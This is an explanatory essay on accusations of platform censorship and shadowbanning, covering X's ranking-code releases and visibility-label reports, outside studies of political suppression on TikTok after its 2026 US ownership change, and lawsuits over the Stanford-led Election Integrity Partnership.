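Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, took X to court for restricting his account in October 2023. He had criticised a European proposal to combat child sexual abuse material, and X's automated system wrongly associated his post with the material itself. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with him as a paying subscriber and had not given him the reasons that the Digital Services Act requires. In a parallel case under EU data protection law, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him and ordered X to explain the logic behind it.

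Mekić had good grounds for suspicion, because he lost reach after criticising a government proposal. He was right that X had restricted him, but the explanation that emerged was a mistaken filter, with no sign that anyone at X wanted to protect the proposal. Creators struggle to tell a filtering error from deliberate suppression by looking at their view counts, and in this case it took litigation. Few people will sue over lost reach, and a ruling about one account doesn't show how often the same filter wrongly restricts others.

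Regulators can examine a whole system. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, over the design of X's blue checkmarks, its archive of adverts and its failure to give researchers access to data. The case didn't decide whether X had restricted anyone unfairly, but researchers could have measured this if X had given them access. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation to cover X's recommendation systems.

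### From the 2023 code to the August 2026 release

Musk published a version of the ranking code on 31 March 2023. According to TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*, he expected the release to be embarrassing at first and said, "Most importantly, we hope to earn your trust." He also said the release should let independent outsiders work out, with reasonable accuracy, what the platform would probably show users.

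The code revealed some of the weights in the scoring formula. For example, a reply that drew a response from the post's author counted 75 times as much as a retweet. The code also contained markers identifying whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Musk himself. News reports described these as tools for monitoring the system's performance, but they could easily reinforce suspicions of political favouritism. The company withheld the trained model, its training data and the code for safety enforcement, and it left the published version largely unchanged after release.

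In December 2022, Musk separately promised an update that would tell users whether Twitter had shadowbanned them, why, and how to appeal. Fortune (2023) reported that an X designer previewed a notice in September 2023 telling a user that a label on the account might reduce its reach. The company gave no launch date and did not release a comparable tool for nearly three more years.

On 20 January 2026 X released new code for its For You feed, which mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. The next substantial release came almost four months later, on 15 May, and included a version of the system that outsiders could run, but with a smaller model than the one X uses. Musk's AI company xAI, which publishes the repository, did not reveal how much larger the real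 model is.

The release of 13 August 2026 added the ranking weights, which X had withheld in January "for security reasons", and code that determines whether X shows a post at all. According to Social Media Today, X said it wanted people to be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their ...". Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, suggested that users feed the code and their own account data to a chatbot and ask what affects their posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes him inviting outsiders to submit improvements to the code.

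### What users can see

Alongside the August code, X launched "Under the Hood", a page where users can download a report on labels that may limit their visibility. X first offered the tool to a randomly chosen group of eligible accounts. To be eligible, an account must be at least a year old and have at least 10 posts in the previous month, so a creator who stops posting because she feels suppressed loses access to the report that might explain why.

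Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) published one of these reports. It covered July 2026, when the blogger posted 383 times. X had labelled two of those posts (0.52%) as possible spam, and according to the report, the label hid them from recommendations to people who didn't follow the account. The account itself had no labels. X generated the report on 8 August, but the account didn't get access to the page until the end of the month, when the decisions were up to two months old.

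The label on those two posts was called "SPAM_HIGH_RECALL". *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, explains that a "high recall" spam filter is set to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches posts that aren't spam. X accepts more of these mistakes when it recommends posts from strangers, and it applies 26 checks to those posts that it doesn't apply to posts from accounts the reader follows. X can therefore hide a post from people who don't follow its author while followers still see it.

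*X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a September update to the report that shows whether X withheld a user's posts in a country after a legal demand, and in which country. *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (popculturenews, 2026) reports that on 30 October X began identifying the labelled posts, but only if fewer than 5% of the account's posts in the period covered carried that label.

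Under that threshold, the blogger with 383 posts could learn which posts had a given label only if there were 19 or fewer. Someone with 20 or fewer posts in the month could never learn which ones X had labelled, because a single post is already at least 5% of the total. A user with a label on a tenth of her posts would see only the number, although she has more reason to want the details than someone with two labelled posts out of 383. The limit may make it harder for spammers to learn from their mistakes, but it also withholds the most useful information from the people X restricts most.

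| What a creator might ask | What Under the Hood shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did X limit my posts last month? | How many posts received each label, and the label's effect | Decisions made since the reporting period |
| Which posts? | The posts, if fewer than 5% carry that label | The posts, if 5% or more carry it |
| Did X limit my whole account? | Any account labels | Effects on reach that don't come from a label |
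| Did a government ask for this? | Whether X withheld posts to comply with local law, and where | Pressure that didn't lead to a recorded restriction |
| Why did X label the post? | A short description, such as possible spam | The full instructions given to the AI systems that judge posts |
| Why did so few people see it? | Only the labels | The post's ranking score for each reader |

A report with no labels therefore doesn't mean that a post kept its full score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several rules that reduce scores without giving anyone a label. If three posts by one author compete for places in the same reader's feed, the third keeps 43.75% of its score. If the reader doesn't follow the author, the system also multiplies the score by 0.75, leaving about 33%. A creator who posts more often after a bad week could lower the score of each extra post and take the result as further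 evidence of suppression. These rules apply to everyone, and publishing them gives creators an explanation for some losses other than being singled out.

### Whether outsiders can audit the system

Most of the researchers' criticism concerned the January release. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for auditing or oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the trained model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar, who studies business technologies, wanted to see the training data.

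The same ranking rules can produce unequal results depending on the training data. The code may never mention a user's party, but the model learns from past behaviour which posts people will like or report. If users often reported posts about trans rights, the model could predict more reports for new posts on the subject and rank them lower. An auditor could read all the code without finding a rule against those posts. To measure the effect, the auditor would need to run real posts through the trained model, or have data on how widely posts were shown.

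The August release addresses part of this criticism, since outsiders can now read the weights and many of the visibility rules. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists what X still withholds, including the production model's trained numbers, some rule files and the instructions for Grox, the part of the system that uses AI models to judge posts. The published code also has the placeholder 9.99 in place of several cut-offs that decide how severe a violation must be. No one outside X can confirm that the published code matches what runs on the live service.

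X withholds the instructions on the grounds that publishing them would help people game the system. That is a reasonable concern about spam, and large platforms don't normally publish such instructions. But outsiders still can't predict what X will show a given user, so X doesn't meet Musk's 2023 test.

So the code can support an audit of rules but not of outcomes. The day after the release, Onyx Digital Intelligence noticed that X's check for coordinated reply spam ignores conversations started by anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers (*Excluded to reduce gameability*, 2026). But readers can't tell from the code whether Republicans or Democrats get fewer views than their posts otherwise would.

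Thickstun, a computer scientist, expects similar problems with chatbots, but the X releases don't test that prediction. The comparison is also limited because outside testers of AI models sometimes get to use the actual model before release, while X's critics had code without the production model. Both groups depend on the company to confirm that they examined the same system the public gets.

### Demoted without a label

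Under the Hood is useful only if restrictions leave labels. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026), also by Bax, argues that some restrictions do not, based on the part of the August code that evaluates replies.

An AI model scores certain replies from zero to three. When a reply gets zero, one part of the program tries to attach a label that can limit its reach, and another saves the zero as the reply's ranking score. The program skips the label if the author has a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments, officials and multilateral bodies. It still saves the zero, so the reply is demoted without a label for Under the Hood to show.

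Bax named the files and the exact version of the code, so anyone can repeat his reading. The other published evidence supports parts of the claim:

- Bax had not seen a report from Under the Hood and inferred that it would list only labels. The file published by Roboin Blog confirms this for July. It contains counts, labels and explanatory notes, but no ranking scores, and neither later update is described as adding them.
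- Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, independently found reply scores in the May release. That confirms the existence of a scoring step, but not the exemption.
- Part of the claim applies less often than it first appears. In the check for coordinated spam, an earlier filter removes most exempt authors before the program scores them. Bax points this out himself. The gap remains in a separate check, which covers conversations where the original author or the person being replied to has more than 15,000 followers, and which has no such filter.

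The central claim, that the program skips the label and saves the score anyway, still depends on Bax's reading alone. His account is detailed and he points out its weaknesses, so it is probably right about the published code. It is unknown whether the live service does the same, or how often. The code includes a counter for skipped labels, but X hasn't published the count.

If Bax is right, the gap affects prominent accounts rather than ordinary creators, who would get the label along with the zero, so it probably doesn't explain most suspicions of shadowbanning. It could still cause trouble, because an official with a grey badge might cite a clean report as proof that X had not restricted his replies. Politicians' complaints also get more attention than other people's, as the 2018 dispute showed.

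The same design leaves a wider gap, because a reply that scores one out of three doesn't get this label either, although the score may well place it lower in the conversation. Whether that counts as demotion or ordinary ranking depends on how one defines demotion, so X and a suspicious user could read the same code and still disagree about whether X had shadowbanned her.

### Whether users changed their minds

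No published evidence shows that any of these disclosures changed how many people think X is suppressing them. X described the October change as a popular request and said in September that people appreciated the transparency, but appreciation from users who write to the company is weak evidence about those who distrust it. Nobody has published a survey of the same users before and after they saw a report, let alone one that measured understanding, perceived fairness, trust and suspicion separately.

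X could easily have tested whether the tool reassured unrestricted users and alerted restricted ones. It initially gave the tool to a random group of eligible accounts, so it could have asked both that group and the remaining eligible accounts how likely they thought it was that X was restricting them, then compared their answers with its own records. If X ran such a comparison, it hasn't released the results.

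The clearest evidence of an effect on users' beliefs is discouraging, though it concerns beliefs about how ranking works rather than whether X suppresses people. After the January release, users posted advice supposedly drawn from the code. One post with more than 350,000 views promised rewards for people who "raise the vibrations of X", and another warned that changing topics hurts reach. Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had published.

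Users also misread the published weights. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234, so they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that a reader will like or report the post, not by the number of likes or reports it has already received. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel even if nobody has reported the post.

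X added a long comment to the code to correct the error, but people who heard about the 468 likes from another user are unlikely to read it. The false version also appeals to people who already suspect sabotage, because it implies that a few hostile users can bury a post by reporting it. Reports don't work that way in the formula, although mass reporting could still affect a post through moderation or the model's later training.

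## TikTok in 2026: outside researchers test a claim of political censorship

Users accused TikTok of political censorship in January 2026. TikTok had no equivalent of X's published code or label reports, so outside researchers had to test the accusation with public posts and view counts.

On 22 January TikTok announced that a group of mostly American investors had taken majority control of its US business. One of the lead investors was Oracle, the software company run by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, kept a minority stake and still owned the recommendation algorithm, which the new company planned to retrain on Americans' data. Many users already feared that Ellison would remake the app to suit Trump.

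### Zero views and a blocked name

Within days, users complained that they couldn't upload videos about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was carrying out immigration raids, or about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, who had died in shootings in Minneapolis that month. Other videos uploaded but seemed to reach nobody. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, posted a video about his bill to let people sue ICE agents, and on 26 January he reported that it had zero views. The news site The Deep Dive collected his complaint and others. One came from a freelance writer who said TikTok had labelled two of three videos "ineligible for recommendation" the day after the sale.

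Some users also found that they couldn't send the name "Epstein" in a private message. Jeffrey Epstein was a sex offender whose past connection to Trump had troubled the administration for months. TikTok automatically notified these users that the message might break its guidelines and had not been sent, "to protect our community". NPR tested this for *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), a report carried by Michigan Public, and found that some accounts could send the name and others couldn't. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was investigating.

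TikTok blamed the wider trouble on a winter storm that had cut power to an Oracle data centre over the weekend of 24 and 25 January and set off "a cascading systems failure", according to its statement in Caixin Global's *TikTok Outage Puts New US Operations to the Test* (2026). Users could expect requests to time out, including when posting videos. TikTok also said the zero view counts were a display error, Brown (2026) reported in *TikTok Users Say They're Being Censored After New Owners Were Announced*, for the libertarian magazine Reason. She believed the company, partly because non-political posts were affected too.

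An outage could easily explain failed uploads and missing views, but it is a poor explanation for a notice citing the guidelines. That notice could have come from a faulty filter or from a new rule that TikTok was introducing to some accounts first. The "ineligible for recommendation" labels came before the storm, but platforms routinely apply such labels, and two of them aren't evidence of a new policy.

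The outage also changes how much a suspicious creator should have inferred from zero views. Ben, the creator in the earlier example, began with a 50% belief that the platform was suppressing him. Suppose he would certainly see zero views if TikTok were suppressing him, and would see them 90% of the time during an outage even if it weren't. Bayes' rule then raises his belief only to about 53%. Someone who didn't know about the outage, and thought an unsuppressed video would almost never get zero views, would have become nearly certain of suppression.

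### California's review

On 26 January Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, announced a review of TikTok and asked the state's Department of Justice to determine whether the company had broken California law. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed content critical of Trump. *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing content critical of Trump*, a wire report in The Standard, noted that the office did not elaborate. According to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*, the office told Politico that in one test staff had tried to send a message containing "Epstein" and had received the warning.

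That test confirmed what users had seen, but it couldn't show why TikTok had refused the message. The word "Epstein" in a private message also isn't necessarily criticism of Trump.

California has never said publicly whether the review ended. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, listed it as "under deliberation" in January, and neither Newsom nor the Department of Justice appears to have published any findings by early December. Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok's Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* objected to the review on legal grounds. It compared the review with Texas and Florida laws that tried to control how platforms moderate, and argued that a state may not police a platform's editorial choices from either political direction. Even a completed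 review would have had trouble persuading Trump's supporters, because a prominent opponent of Trump had ordered it and announced part of the result on the first day.

### Recipes, the Oscars and immigration raids

Benjamin Guinaudeau, a political scientist at Université Laval, and seven co-authors published the first systematic test, *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, in Good Authority. They tracked public videos whose descriptions or metadata contained certain keywords. Three keywords concerned the disputed events ("ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good"), two were other political words ("trump" and "epstein"), and two were nonpolitical ("recipe" and "oscar"). They analyzed more than 100,000 videos, according to the NPR story *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (Michigan Public, 2026).

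The non-political words make it possible to distinguish censorship from the effects of the outage. If TikTok had blocked videos about ICE, posts about ICE should have fallen while people went on posting recipes. Instead, posts on every topic dropped almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the outage, and the disputed topics recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also collapsed after the outage and then began to rebound.

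The recovery is better evidence about censorship than the collapse on 25 January, because a ban on one subject can't be detected when nobody can post anything. If the company had introduced a broad ban that weekend, posts about ICE would have stayed low after posts about recipes returned, but Guinaudeau and his co-authors did not see this.

They listed several things that their data could not rule out:

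- TikTok might have removed or demoted a small number of posts, too few to change the overall trend.
- It might have held back anti-Trump posts about ICE while other posts with the same keywords, such as pro-Trump ones, made up the difference.
- It might have restricted private posts, or subjects outside the chosen keywords. The researchers had no access to private messages, so they could not examine the blocking of "Epstein" there.

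The researchers also could not see what TikTok put in anyone's For You feed, so they could not directly test the complaint that politics had disappeared from it. The shootings in Minneapolis were a major news story, which made any suppression harder to detect. Rising interest would have increased posts and views while suppression reduced them, so a moderate restriction could have gone unnoticed.

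The data also stop on 29 January, one week after the sale and before the algorithm's retraining. TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm under its new owners. Guinaudeau told NPR that TikTok could say "just about anything" about such changes and outsiders couldn't verify it.

### Counting the same accounts thousands of times

In a second study, covering a later month, Ibrahim and Girmay tested a narrower question, whether TikTok gave one side of a political dispute less reach than the other. They used Google searches for prominent voices to find 67 accounts with known positions on immigration enforcement, Trump, or Israel and Palestine. They picked both sides from the same range of sizes, from about 2,500 to 22 million followers. From 3 to 28 April 2026, their software recorded the public counters on these accounts' videos every hour, collecting 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos.

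Three AI models then voted on which videos were about the disputed topics, and 940 qualified. The researchers assigned each video the political side of the account that posted it, so a model's misreading could not put a video on the wrong side. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

Next, they pooled all the hourly readings to compare the two sides, as many earlier studies had done. For Israel and Palestine, this gave a p-value of 6.7 × 10^-147, which is a decimal point followed by 146 zeros and then 67. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the two sides really did equally well. One this small appears to prove that TikTok treated pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian videos differently.

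Then they gave each account a single value, the median reach of its videos on the topic, and compared the accounts.

| What the researchers counted, for Israel and Palestine | How many | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 25 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Videos | Hundreds | 0.24 | 0.0004 |
| Hourly readings | Tens of thousands | No more than 0.24 | 6.7 × 10^-147 |

The effect size here is Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. Every pro-Israeli account is paired with every pro-Palestinian account, and delta is the share of pairs in which the pro-Israeli account had higher reach minus the share in which the pro-Palestinian account did. An effect of 0.06 means that the pro-Israeli account had higher reach in about 53% of pairs and the pro-Palestinian account in about 47%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in five.

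The pooled test goes wrong because it treats every reading as new evidence, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. A researcher could compare heights in two towns by measuring 13 people from one and 12 from the other. If she measured them again every hour for five months, she would have about 90,000 measurements and know those 25 heights extremely well, but she would know no more about the two towns than she did after the first hour.

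A standard formula shows how little the extra readings added. Ibrahim and Girmay had 90,174 readings of 450 videos about Israel and Palestine, or about 200 per video. Readings of the same video were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means exact copies. The formula gives the factor by which the data overstate their own size:

1 + (readings per video − 1) × similarity = 1 + 199 × 0.98 ≈ 196

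Dividing 90,174 by 196 gives the equivalent of about 460 independent readings, roughly one per video. Even that is too high for a comparison of political sides, because the videos came from only 25 accounts.

The effect size also fell, from 0.24 among videos to 0.06 among accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay emphasise the p-value and describe the effect as essentially unchanged, but the fourfold drop also needs explaining. A few busy accounts probably drove much of the gap among videos, since the number of relevant videos per account ranged from one to more than a hundred.

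### Shuffling the labels

To check the two methods, the researchers randomly reassigned the accounts' political labels 3,000 times. Any difference between the resulting groups would be due to chance, and a sound test at the usual threshold should wrongly detect a real difference about 5% of the time. The account-level test did so about 4% of the time. The test that pooled the hourly readings did so 95% of the time, so an analyst using it would almost always have reported political suppression, even with random labels.

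The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. Accounts with more followers tend to get fewer views per follower. In the Trump data, an account with ten times as many followers could expect only about 5.4 times as many views, or about half as many per follower. In the Israel and Palestine data, views hardly rose with followers at all, and the typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. Even if both got the same number of views, the pro-Palestinian account would have had fewer views per follower, which could make it look as if TikTok were hiding it.

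Differences in timing and language also caused confusion. The software typically caught pro-Palestinian videos within an hour of posting and pro-Israeli ones after 128 hours, by which time they had gathered more views. Most of the pro-Palestinian videos were in Arabic, compared with almost none of the pro-Israeli ones.

These mistakes are common. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a peer-reviewed comparison of 318 TikTok videos about the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, which treated each video as independent although the two sides' average follower counts differed about tenfold. They also discuss a widely circulated Network Contagion Research Institute report that compared hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram and inferred that content was probably being deliberately suppressed, but gave no estimate of uncertainty. In a third analysis, the average pro-Palestinian video had nearly five times as many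 views as the average pro-Israeli one, but the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer. A few viral videos can cause this difference, and advocates for either side could quote the figure that supported their case.

Researchers can get a misleading answer without cheating, because reasonable choices of method can change the result. Ibrahim and Girmay tried 24 defensible combinations of outcome, language and unit of counting, and 19 gave a statistically significant result, some in one direction and some in the other. They had fixed their main analysis in writing before running any tests, which kept them from choosing the most striking combination afterwards. Creators who compare their own view counts face the same problem on a smaller scale, because checking a disappointing video 30 times still gives them data on only one video.

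### How large a gap the study could have missed

With so few accounts, the researchers could detect only large differences. For the Trump videos, the data were compatible with effects from −0.34 to 0.49. At 0.49, a pro-Trump account would beat an anti-Trump one in about three pairs out of four. The study excludes a larger gap, but many creators would consider a smaller one outrageous. If the true effect had been 0.5, this design would have missed it about a third of the time.

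In a second analysis, the researchers compared individual videos, adjusting for follower count and the age of the video and allowing for similarities among videos from the same account. They estimated that pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 6 times (converted from the logarithms they report). A method better suited to small numbers of accounts gave a p-value of 0.22, so the gap may well be due to chance. But it is in the direction that TikTok's critics would predict, and the data can't exclude a twofold difference. Among videos that the software had caught within a day of posting, the account-level comparison gave an effect in the opposite direction (−0.27), which is also compatible with chance.

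The study had other limits. The accounts were hand-picked prominent voices, and small creators who make a few political videos may fare differently. The researchers also compared one side's political videos with the other's, so they would have missed a general demotion of politics that lowered both. Guinaudeau and his co-authors had a better chance of detecting one because they compared politics with recipes. The test also took place in April, too late to settle what TikTok did in January.

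Videos by opponents of Trump and supporters of the Palestinians drew more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents' videos, with effects of 0.51 and 0.64. Ibrahim and Girmay argue that people may be mistaking a more engaged audience for a suppressed one. That is plausible, since creators whose audience responds warmly may wonder why they don't have more viewers. But hiding posts from strangers while leaving them visible to loyal followers would also raise likes per view. The researchers accept that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression, and their case also depends on having found no gap in reach.

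An earlier audit that Ibrahim also worked on did find a political skew on TikTok. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) used hundreds of dummy accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia to watch about 394,000 videos. Accounts trained on Republican videos received 11.8% more videos that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. Nature published the research in 2026, according to *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026).

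The two results can both be right. The dummy accounts showed what the feed offered new users in three states before the sale, whereas the April study measured how many views established accounts got from all users. A skew in the feed does not prove that anyone at the company chose a side, but TikTok users who suspected a pro-Republican tilt had some evidence from before Ellison's group arrived.

### What an auditor can tell a suspicious user

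The researchers behind the April study say they can't draw a conclusion about immigration enforcement, the subject that set off the January dispute, because they had too little data. Only 11 accounts posted anything relevant, 21 videos in all. The comparison found no significant gap (p = 0.93), but that isn't evidence that there was no suppression, because the range of plausible effects (−0.67 to 0.73) includes severe suppression of either side. On Trump and on Israel and Palestine, they had enough accounts to provide evidence against very large gaps.

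An auditor could tell an anti-Trump creator that accounts like hers did not, as a group, have drastically less reach in April than accounts on the other side. But finding out whether TikTok had demoted her video about an ICE raid would require knowing what score the ranking system gave the video and whether any rule had lowered it. View counts depend on both the platform's decision to show a video and viewers' decisions to watch it, and collecting more of them would not separate the two.

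TikTok could close much of this gap by letting researchers examine its logs, or run trials that change the ranking for a random share of consenting users, as Facebook and Instagram did with academics during the 2020 election. Researchers could learn from the logs what the system did, but not why. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told NPR that the new owners would have to earn Americans' trust, and suggested they welcome academic researchers and hire well-respected liberals.

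External evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when a company gives them a short time with a model and they find no dangerous ability. The ability may be absent, or the test may have been too weak to reveal it. Asking a model one question a thousand times also isn't the same as running a thousand different tests. The comparison has limits, since evaluators can choose what to ask and repeat it under controlled conditions, while TikTok's auditors had to rely on whatever people posted. It also compares only methods, and doesn't show that the public would react the same way to both kinds of finding.

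Guinaudeau and his co-authors worry that false accusations could encourage the behaviour they condemn. If people will accuse a company of favouring the government whether or not it does, the company may as well do so and benefit. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend". But they offer no evidence that any platform has reasoned this way, and public accusations also have benefits. The accusation against TikTok led the company to say publicly that its rules had not changed, and prompted eight academics to check.

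### How users responded

No one seems to have measured how TikTok users reacted to either study. The closest evidence is a Harris Poll from March 2026, taken between the Guinaudeau analysis and the July paper. More than half of Gen Z users felt that TikTok was more censored than a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Gen Z May Be 'Over' TikTok, Report Finds*. Sixty percent trusted it less than they used to. MediaPost links this fall in trust to the new American ownership, but the same users had other complaints. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is already nostalgic for TikTok*, reports that 53% found the app more commercial than a year before and 72% found its content staged.

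The poll shows that the suspicion was still common weeks after the analysis appeared. It can't show that people had read the analysis and rejected it, and most had probably never heard of it. The researchers themselves were unwilling to clear TikTok completely. A commentator for UnHerd (2026), who ran some searches himself in January, likewise concluded that TikTok was probably not censoring anyone, but called this "a far weaker reassurance than it sounds".

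A survey question about the strictness of TikTok's rules showed less concern. Verasight's *Among TikTok users, many call its rules moderately strict* (2026) reports a May survey of 504 American adults, in which 13% called TikTok's rules and norms about what people can say very or extremely strict and 37% didn't use the app, so about one in five users considered them that strict. But a person can think the rules themselves are lenient and still believe that the company breaks them to protect a politician.

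People's behaviour changed less than their opinions. Daily US users fell from 92 million to between 86 and 88 million after the sale, then recovered to 90 million, according to SimilarWeb figures in EMARKETER's *Trust in TikTok's growth and algorithm sways after US transition*. By O'Neill's test, which looks at what people do when they have a choice, most users did not distrust TikTok enough to leave. But leaving means giving up an audience or a favourite feed, and the figures would look the same if users believed in the censorship but stayed and stopped posting about politics.

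## The Stanford Internet Observatory and other overseers accused of censorship

After the 2020 presidential election, some Americans who thought platforms were suppressing them also began to suspect the researchers who monitor platforms. The best-documented case concerns the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research programme that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, founded in 2019 to study online abuse.

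### How the 2020 project worked

About 10,000 state and local offices run American elections, and in 2020 no federal agency had the job of correcting false claims about voting from within the country. Student interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, noticed the gap and raised it with the Observatory. The Observatory's leaders consulted CISA and formed the Election Integrity Partnership with a University of Washington research centre, the analytics firm Graphika and a laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The Partnership began work 100 days before the election.

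*The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, describes how analysts opened a "ticket", a record in a shared database, for each suspicious claim. Tickets covered false information about how to vote, attempts to scare people away from voting, encouragement of voter fraud, and false or misleading claims that undermined confidence in the results, but not claims about the candidates themselves. One analyst archived the posts and looked for an outside fact-check, such as one from a local election official. A senior analyst traced the claim's origin and spread, and a manager decided whether to alert anyone. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, staff could add the platform's representative to the ticket.

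On 13 October 2020, for example, a civil society group reported a well-meant Facebook post whose voting advice didn't apply in every state. An analyst found that people were copying the text onto other platforms. A senior analyst alerted Facebook and Twitter, and a manager alerted the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that connects election officials. The ticket stayed open until the platforms responded.

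### What the platforms did with the reports

The Partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope between September and November, and 72% concerned claims that undermined confidence in the results. Staff shared 363 tickets with at least one outside organisation, including 220 with Twitter. In December 2020 the researchers ran software that visited all 4,832 links in the tickets. Platforms had labelled 21% of them and put 1% behind a warning, and another 13% were no longer available. The software found no action on the remaining 65%. It could not detect demotion or tell whether a missing post had been removed by the platform or deleted by its author.

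These figures don't show how much difference the reports made. The platforms had their own rules and moderators, and might have labelled many of these posts anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing reported posts with similar posts that nobody reported. The reports could also have had more influence than the 4,832 links suggest, because analysts usually listed only a few examples of a claim. The Partnership compared 15 platforms' election rules as well and credited this work with "tangible positive changes", and a stricter rule could affect posts that never appeared in a ticket.

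### The accusation of censorship by proxy

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from suppressing lawful speech, but it doesn't bind private companies or private universities. Critics argued that federal officials had got around it by having researchers ask for removals that the officials could not order themselves.

In November 2023 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Partnership's ticket data and a report whose subtitle accused the government of partnering with universities "to Censor Americans' Free Speech". According to the Washington Examiner, the report stated that CISA had established the Partnership. The Partnership says that students proposed it and that its organisers consulted CISA.

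Missouri and Louisiana had already sued the federal government in 2022, joined by five people whose posts had been restricted by platforms. The five included Jay Bhattacharya, the professor whom Twitter had put on its "Trends Blacklist"; Jim Hoft, who runs the website Gateway Pundit; and Jill Hines, a Louisiana campaigner against mask and vaccine mandates. The plaintiffs alleged that the Partnership had given federal agencies a "concierge-like service" for requesting censorship. In July 2023 a federal judge, Terry Doughty, issued an injunction that barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove protected speech, or from working with the Observatory to do so. An appeals court later struck out the part about the Observatory.

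Hines and Hoft also sued Stanford. Hines's case illustrates how suspicion of a platform can spread to an overseer. Facebook had restricted her posts, but Stanford found no evidence that its researchers had reported or even read them. Hoft had better grounds for suspicion, because the Partnership named Gateway Pundit as one of the two websites that spread the most misinformation in its data. But Twitter had restricted some of his posts under its own rule against sharing intimate images without consent.

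### Stanford's reply

Stanford University (2023) answered the accusation in a brief to the Supreme Court, although it was not a defendant. It argued that only the platforms could remove posts, and that the First Amendment protected its researchers' right to study posts and report them to companies. Its account of CISA's role relied partly on sworn testimony by CISA official Brian Scully that the agency had not coordinated the project's contacts with platforms.

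The brief also listed errors in Doughty's ruling. He had written that the project's tickets covered almost 22 million posts on Twitter alone. That figure was the researchers' later estimate of how many tweets had mentioned any of the false stories they studied, including tweets that refuted them. It is more than 4,500 times the number of links in the tickets. Doughty had also written that Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, had said the project was designed to "get around" legal limits, but the transcript he cited does not contain those words.

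The brief is less convincing where it minimises what the project did. Three passages look different beside the Partnership's own report:

- Stanford wrote that no government entity had submitted tickets except the State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office that countered foreign propaganda, which sent 17. This is true only because state and local election officials reported through the Center for Internet Security. That nonprofit filed 101 tickets, 16% of the total, and most of its reports came from election officials.
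- Stanford wrote that the projects had alerted platforms "in limited cases". The Partnership shared about a third of its tickets with Twitter alone.
- Stanford defined misinformation as false information. The introduction to the Partnership's report uses a broader definition that includes misleading or exaggerated claims, and 18% of its tickets involved content taken out of context.

The third difference matters most to people whose posts the analysts reported. A real video showed a Pennsylvania polling station wrongly turning away a poll watcher. The Partnership treated the case as misinformation because partisans used it to claim that officials were hiding illegal activity inside. That judgement is defensible, but someone who had posted the video could fairly say that it showed a real event. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of their tickets, partly because some claims could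 not be checked.

None of this shows that federal officials chose which posts to report. Even InfluenceWatch, a database run by a conservative research group, states that no evidence of collusion with a government agency emerged, though it notes that most of the reported links came from right-of-centre sources. As with the removal of conservatives' posts on social media, that imbalance could result from bias or from one side posting more false claims about voting. The Partnership found more false claims on the right in 2020, when the Republican president was alleging fraud, but it also documented some that spread almost entirely on the left.

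### What the Supreme Court decided

In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the injunction by six votes to three. According to the official summary of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, or the right to bring the case. To get an order against future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something a federal official had done.

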